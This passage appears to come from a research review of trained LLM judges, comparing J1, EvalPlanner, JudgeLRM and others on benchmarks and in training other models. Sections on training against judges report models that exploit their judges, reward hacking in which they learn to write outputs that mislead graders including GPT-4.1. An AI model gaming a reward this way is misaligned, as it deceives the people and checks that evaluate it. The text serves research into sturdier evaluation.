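Reasoning may reduce the number of labels a judge needs. The 8B J1 does about as well on votes as Armo, a scalar model of the same size, with roughly 1/45 as many pairs. J1 started from a capable instruction-tuned model and kept its ability to write, so it had less to learn from its 22,000 pairs. At 70B, J1 beats every scalar model in the table on checkable pairs, but not on votes.

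### J1 and EvalPlanner

Comparing J1 with EvalPlanner, which learned from the same pairs through two rounds of direct preference optimization, helps to separate the effect of the data from the effect of reinforcement learning. (JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval scores are position-consistent.)

| Accuracy (%) | 8B: Llama, EvalPlanner, J1 | 70B: Llama, EvalPlanner, J1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 54.7, 53.0, 59.2 | 65.7, 70.2, 72.9 |
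| RM-Bench | 54.0, 68.1, 73.4 | 69.5, 82.1, 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3, 30.2, 42.0 | 48.6, 56.6, 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2, 45.3, 48.3 | 52.2, 65.4, 69.3 |

At 70B, EvalPlanner had already achieved most of J1's improvement over Llama. EvalPlanner gained 12.6 points on RM-Bench, compared with J1's 13.2, and 4.5 points on PPE Correctness, compared with J1's 7.2. On human votes, neither judge improved much on Llama, and J1 leads EvalPlanner by only 0.7 points. At this size, the shared pairs and learning to reason about them in some way seem to matter more than the choice of GRPO.

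The training method matters more at 8B. EvalPlanner scored below the original Llama on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, while J1 improved on both. But J1's lead over EvalPlanner on PPE Correctness shrinks from 6.2 points to 1.8 (39.1% vs. 37.3%) when a judge has to be right with the responses in both orders.

EvalPlanner also differs from J1 in its prompt, which asks the judge to write an evaluation plan and then carry it out. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8B J1 with such a prompt to see whether it mattered. Some scores rose and others fell, none by more than about two points. The JudgeBench score rose from 42.0 to 44.3, while agreement with human votes fell from 60.3 to 59.1. The prompt therefore doesn't explain J1's advantage.

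Both judges reason, so their results can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Measuring that effect would require a version of J1 trained to give only a verdict, which Whitehouse and colleagues don't report.

### Which questions need reasoning?

Chen and colleagues at the National University of Singapore trained a judge that gives its scores before any explanation. They used supervised training on the same GPT-4 scores that JudgeLRM learned from. At 7B, this judge agrees with people on 73.6% of PandaLM pairs, compared with 64.0% for the original Qwen and 78.3% for JudgeLRM. Supervised training produces about two-thirds of JudgeLRM's gain at this size, but less than a quarter at 3B (2.1 of 9.2 points).

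JudgeLRM's lead over the supervised judge doesn't come only from reasoning. Removing the parts of the reward for closely matching GPT-4's scores and for a wide enough gap between the two responses' scores lowered the 7B judge's agreement from 78.3% to 75.8%, erasing more than half of its lead. Adding a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens left agreement at 78.3% but lowered F1 from 75.1 to 71.3.

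To show that reasoning was responsible for the gains, Chen and colleagues looked at whether JudgeLRM improved most on questions that need reasoning. They prompted a model to rate, from 1 to 10, how much reasoning it takes to judge each PandaLM pair, and counted pairs rated 5 or higher as needing reasoning. They compared five groups of apps.

| App group | Pairs that need reasoning | F1 gain over supervised judge | F1 gain over original Qwen |
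|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and media | 56 of 195 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| Everyday life | 46 of 190 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Search and information | 20 of 108 | 2.3 | 16.4 |
| Social and professional networking | 12 of 104 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Office work | 7 of 105 | 0.0 | 15.2 |

The correlation between improvement and the share of pairs that need reasoning is about 0.98 when JudgeLRM is compared with the supervised judge. The paper reports a correlation coefficient of 0.20, but this appears to be the slope of the fitted line, y = 0.2x − 1.05. With that slope, a group with 10 percentage points more reasoning pairs tends to have a gain about 2 points larger.

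Even a correlation that high is weak evidence, because it rests on five data points and depends on the baseline. The paper's text describes the baseline as the original Qwen, and with that baseline the correlation is about −0.51. The supervised judge had already gained 15 points on office work, which left JudgeLRM little to add there. The pattern may reflect where supervised training works more than where reasoning helps.

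Group averages also can't show which pairs improved. Even in entertainment, 71% of the pairs supposedly need no reasoning, and the gain could have come from those. Scoring the 141 pairs that need reasoning separately from the other 561 would be a more direct test.

The ratings are doubtful. One pair has x = 2 and x = 0 as solutions to x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The rater gave it a 3 because checking takes only simple arithmetic, but then wrongly stated that x = 2 is correct, when it makes the left side −20. All three human annotators called the pair a tie. The rater gave a 7 to a pair of study notes on US history, which most readers would find easier to judge than the equation.

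### Judges trained on a single checkable domain

The most direct test of whether skill at judging checkable answers transfers to open-ended responses would be to train a judge only on math or code pairs and then test it on chat. With J1's data, researchers could train one copy of Llama on the 5,000 MATH pairs and another on 5,000 of the WildChat pairs, then compare how often each copy and the original model agree with human votes. If the MATH copy improved about as much as the WildChat copy, the gain would have to come from something other than practice on open-ended requests. The published experiments on J1, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM don't include such a test.

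In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on code alone. JURIST is a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters that compares programs in pairs and votes for the better one. Its labels come from running the programs against unit tests, not from human preferences. But it was evaluated only on two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, so the effect of this training on judging chat responses is unknown.

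JURIST's results suggest that transfer can be incomplete even within code. The judge trains on weaker models' programs for older, easier problems, then judges stronger models' programs for newer problems. Qin and colleagues used a small set of harder problems to learn how much weight to give each kind of training problem, which raised accuracy on hard test problems from 69.0% to 71.6%, averaged over ten runs of the judge. Simply adding the harder problems to the training data didn't help. If the match between training and test problems matters this much within code, training on code may not help much in judging condolence notes, although only a test on chat could confirm that.

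When JURIST, the trained judge, picked programs without writing any reasoning, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 83.2% overall and from 73.8% to 70.5% on hard problems. Each drop amounts to two problems in a test of 131. The choice of program matters on only 31 of the 131, because on the rest the candidate programs all pass or all fail. On those 31, JURIST picked a working program 28 times with reasoning and 26 times without.

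## Whether better judging holds up when the judge trains another model

Developers want better judges largely to train better models, but a judge's scores on fixed test sets don't reliably predict how well it will do that. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against reasoning and non-reasoning judges, then had a stronger judge score the results. Models trained against non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them, while models trained against the best reasoning judges kept scoring well with the stronger judge. But those reasoning judges had learned from the stronger judge's chains of thought, and reasoning judges that hadn't did no better than non-reasoning ones.

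### Why fixed pairs can mislead

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually measure a judge's accuracy on a varied collection of responses, but during training the judge scores only the current model's responses. If those differ a lot from the benchmark's responses, the benchmark score may be misleading.

Training widens this difference, because the model moves toward whatever the judge rates highly. Suppose a user wants a note thanking a neighbor for feeding her cat, and the judge overrates notes that quote a proverb. If only one response in a thousand quotes one, the flaw lowers the judge's accuracy on a fixed test by at most about 0.2 points. But suppose the model writes eight notes during GRPO training, and the judge gives 9 to the one with a proverb and 6 to each of the others. The proverb note gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38.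 After enough updates, most of the notes quote proverbs and the judge overrates nearly all of them, although its benchmark score hasn't changed.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a judge picks the best of several responses. It also finds that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient when the judge supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

### Training against judges that learned from gpt-oss-120b

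Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge. The experiment had four steps:

1. The reference judge scored responses from 0 to 9, using high reasoning effort. The prompts and responses came from the Tulu 3 preference data, and yielded about 164,000 training examples.
2. Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, learned to reproduce the reference judge's chain of thought and score, and then went through GRPO.
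3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, on about 117,000 other prompts.
4. The reference judge scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts at different points in training.

In step 2, the GRPO reward is 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where ŝ is the judge's predicted score and s is the reference score. If the judge gives no valid score, the reward is −1. When the reference score is 8, predicting 6 gets a reward of 0.95 and predicting 2 gets 0.56. This step mostly fixed formatting. After imitation alone, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, and GRPO cut that to less than 1%.

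Most of the trained models eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from the judge they trained against. With non-reasoning judges, their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell, whatever the judge's size. A larger judge delayed the fall and generally allowed a higher peak. Liu and colleagues also penalized Llama for drifting from its starting point, using four penalty strengths, but it still exploited the 14B judge.

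The reference judge's scores kept rising for models trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues found that the models got these high scores by learning to write outputs that mislead judges, including GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark.

The late jump in scores is therefore poor evidence that the responses got better. The slow rise before it is more encouraging, but the study didn't collect human ratings of responses from that period, which would be needed to confirm a real improvement.

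### What made the reasoning judges different

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed examples did not predict whether it would still judge well when used to train another model. The table shows this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for models trained against it |
|---|---|---|
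| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Never become high |
| 8B reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Never become high |
| 8B reasoning, imitation of medium-effort reasoning, then GRPO | 86.0 | Better than with low effort, but below high effort on average |
| 4B reasoning, imitation of high-effort reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | Become high |
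| 8B reasoning, imitation of high-effort reasoning, then GRPO | 89.3 | Become high |

The 4B judge in the sixth row agreed with the reference judge less often than the 14B score-only judge did, but the models trained against the 4B judge scored much higher. The rubrics came from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, so giving a non-reasoning judge the reference judge's criteria wasn't enough.

The judges trained only with GRPO also wrote a chain of thought, but models exploited them much as they exploited the non-reasoning judges. This matters for claim (c) because J1 and JudgeLRM also learned by reinforcement learning without first imitating another judge's reasoning. Their gains on fixed test sets don't show that they would resist exploitation. The experiment also gives little support to claim (a), because when Qwen3-4B served as a reasoning judge without any judge training, the models trained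 against it improved only slightly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may be critical. Another possibility is that a judge trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also learns its flaws. A model that exploits those flaws will often score well with gpt-oss-120b too, which it would not do if the judge's flaws were different. The results fit both explanations, including the effect of reasoning length. High-effort chains averaged 982 tokens and low-effort ones 43, so the high-effort judge had far more of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to copy.

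Smaller judges were weaker. Models also exploited the 1.7B reasoning judge, though less severely than the non-reasoning judge of the same size. In a smaller experiment with 8B judges that compared two responses at a time, training against the reasoning judge again led to high scores from the reference judge, while training against the non-reasoning judge did not. Training against pairwise judges took about six times as long because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses.

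### What a model can show as the reference

A model used as the reference judge can apply one standard to thousands of responses at every stage of training, which would be very expensive with people. A growing gap between its scores and the training judge's can show that the model being trained is exploiting the training judge. If the scores stay close, the responses may be good, or both judges may be making the same mistake.

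Agreeing with gpt-oss-120b is also different from agreeing with people. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that gpt-oss-120b matches 64.5% of the human votes in PPE, slightly less than the much smaller Qwen3-14B at 65.2%. A judge that copied gpt-oss-120b perfectly would therefore predict those votes no better than Qwen3-14B does without further training.

The reference, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model, so measuring agreement with it may favor judges that reason. Before any judge training, Qwen3-8B agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 85.0% of pairs when Qwen3-8B reasoned and 79.8% when it didn't. The gap could mean that reasoning improves judgment, or only that reasoning models tend to reach similar verdicts.

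### Equal accuracy, different results

Lai and colleagues found a similar problem without relying on one reference judge. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a specialized reasoning judge, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including PPE. But when each served as the judge for training Qwen3-8B, that model's average score on a range of tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

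The paper attributes this to the judges' reasons. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether the judges reached each correct verdict for the same reasons given in a reference explanation. On PPE, 62.4% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 36.9% of Qwen3-14B's.

Lai and colleagues then trained their own judges by reinforcement learning. They rewarded some judges for matching the label and others only for matching both the label and the reasons. They used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B.

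| Judge | Judge's accuracy on human votes (%) | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 | AIME 2025 | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 62.2 | 79.4 | 46.6 | 64.8 | 58.1 |
| … trained on labels | 63.7 | 84.3 | 53.1 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| … trained on labels and reasons | 63.6 | 89.2 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 65.2 | 83.7 | 51.0 | 64.1 | 59.1 |
| … trained on labels | 65.7 | 88.1 | 55.9 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
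| … trained on labels and reasons | 65.7 | 92.6 | 60.2 | 67.2 | 61.7 |

(The last four columns are scores for the copy of Qwen3-8B trained against each judge.)

Training a judge on labels raised the scores of the model it then trained by 4 to 7 points on WildBench and Arena-Hard, which consist largely of open-ended requests, but the average over all eight benchmarks barely changed. The gains are some of the best evidence that claim (c) has practical value. However, language models grade both benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust such grades when a model has been trained against a judge.

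Judges trained on reasons as well did better, though their accuracy on human votes was almost the same. Lai and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.22 between a judge's accuracy on those votes and the trained model's average score. The correlation was 0.96 when a verdict counted only if its reasons were also right. Both figures come from a handful of judges. The judges' accuracies were also close together, which tends to weaken a correlation, so a much less accurate judge might still train a much worse model. Gemini both wrote the PPE explanations and checked the judges against them, so a judge could do well partly by reasoning like Gemini.

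If reasons matter this much, reasoning could make a judge more useful without raising its accuracy. Switching from Qwen3-4B's ordinary version to its thinking version raised accuracy on human votes only from 60.4% to 61.5%, but cut the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons from 44.8% to 33.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern, with slightly lower accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2's mismatches rose slightly.

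The same measure counts against claim (b). The two 32B versions of RM-R1 matched human votes at similar rates (65.6% and 64.9%), but the one that started from an ordinary Instruct model had mismatched reasons in 30.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 46.5% for the one that started from a distilled reasoning model. The Instruct-based version had learned to imitate Claude and o3, which may have made its explanations more like Gemini's. Lai and colleagues didn't train models against either version.

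### Choosing among sampled answers

A judge can also improve a model's output without training the model, by choosing among several answers. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, ICML 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called JETTS. In its main task, a model writes ten responses to each prompt. It produces the default response by always taking the most probable next token, and the other nine with some randomness. The judge compares all 45 pairs in both orders and picks the response with the most wins.

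JETTS measures the judge's helpfulness as:

h = (score of the judge's picks − score of the default responses) / (best possible score − score of the default responses)

A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that does worse than simply keeping the default response gets a negative number. These are the results when SFR-Judge 70B, one of the two best judges at this task, chose among responses from Llama-3.1-70B:

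| Test set | Default response | Judge's pick | Best of ten | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 43.8 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 0.33 |
| CHAMP (competition math) | 47.4 | 48.2 | 71.5 | 0.03 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 75.6 | 75.6 | 90.9 | 0.00 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 45.4 | 42.6 | 62.6 | −0.16 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 35.5 | 46.9 | 61.9 | 0.43 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 84.3 | 83.0 | 92.4 | −0.16 |

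Averaged over all the models that wrote responses, nearly every judge helped most with instruction following, helped less with math, and made code worse. The instruction-following gain comes from AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 Turbo grades. On IFEval, the other benchmark in that category, which a program grades, the judges didn't help on average. The judges' apparent strength on open-ended responses is therefore agreement with another language model.

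Despite the gains in math, no judge reliably beat the simpler method of taking the most common of the ten answers on the two math sets where a program can extract the final answer. Judges much smaller than the model they were helping tended to make its math results worse.

JETTS also separates judges that score similarly on RewardBench. The 8B and 70B versions of Skywork-Critic differ by about 4 points on RewardBench, but their average helpfulness on JETTS is 0.04 and 0.18. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because its pairs come from different models, so a judge can often pick the winner by style. In JETTS, all ten responses come from the same model.

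The ten judges in JETTS predate J1 and RM-R1 and were trained by imitation or direct preference optimization, so the benchmark doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would help. Judges that wrote out their reasons had no clear advantage. Skywork-Critic 70B, which gives only a verdict, was about as helpful as SFR-Judge 70B, which explains its choices. When a model revised its answer using a judge's critiques, the result never beat both the default response and the judge's pick from ten samples. Many critiques focused on style and missed actual mistakes.

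Zhou and colleagues also used the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, and the responses it picked were about as good as the default ones. Specialized judges of similar size helped much more with instruction following and somewhat more with math, but were often worse with code. Their training data included code, so training on a mixture of tasks did not improve judging on every task.
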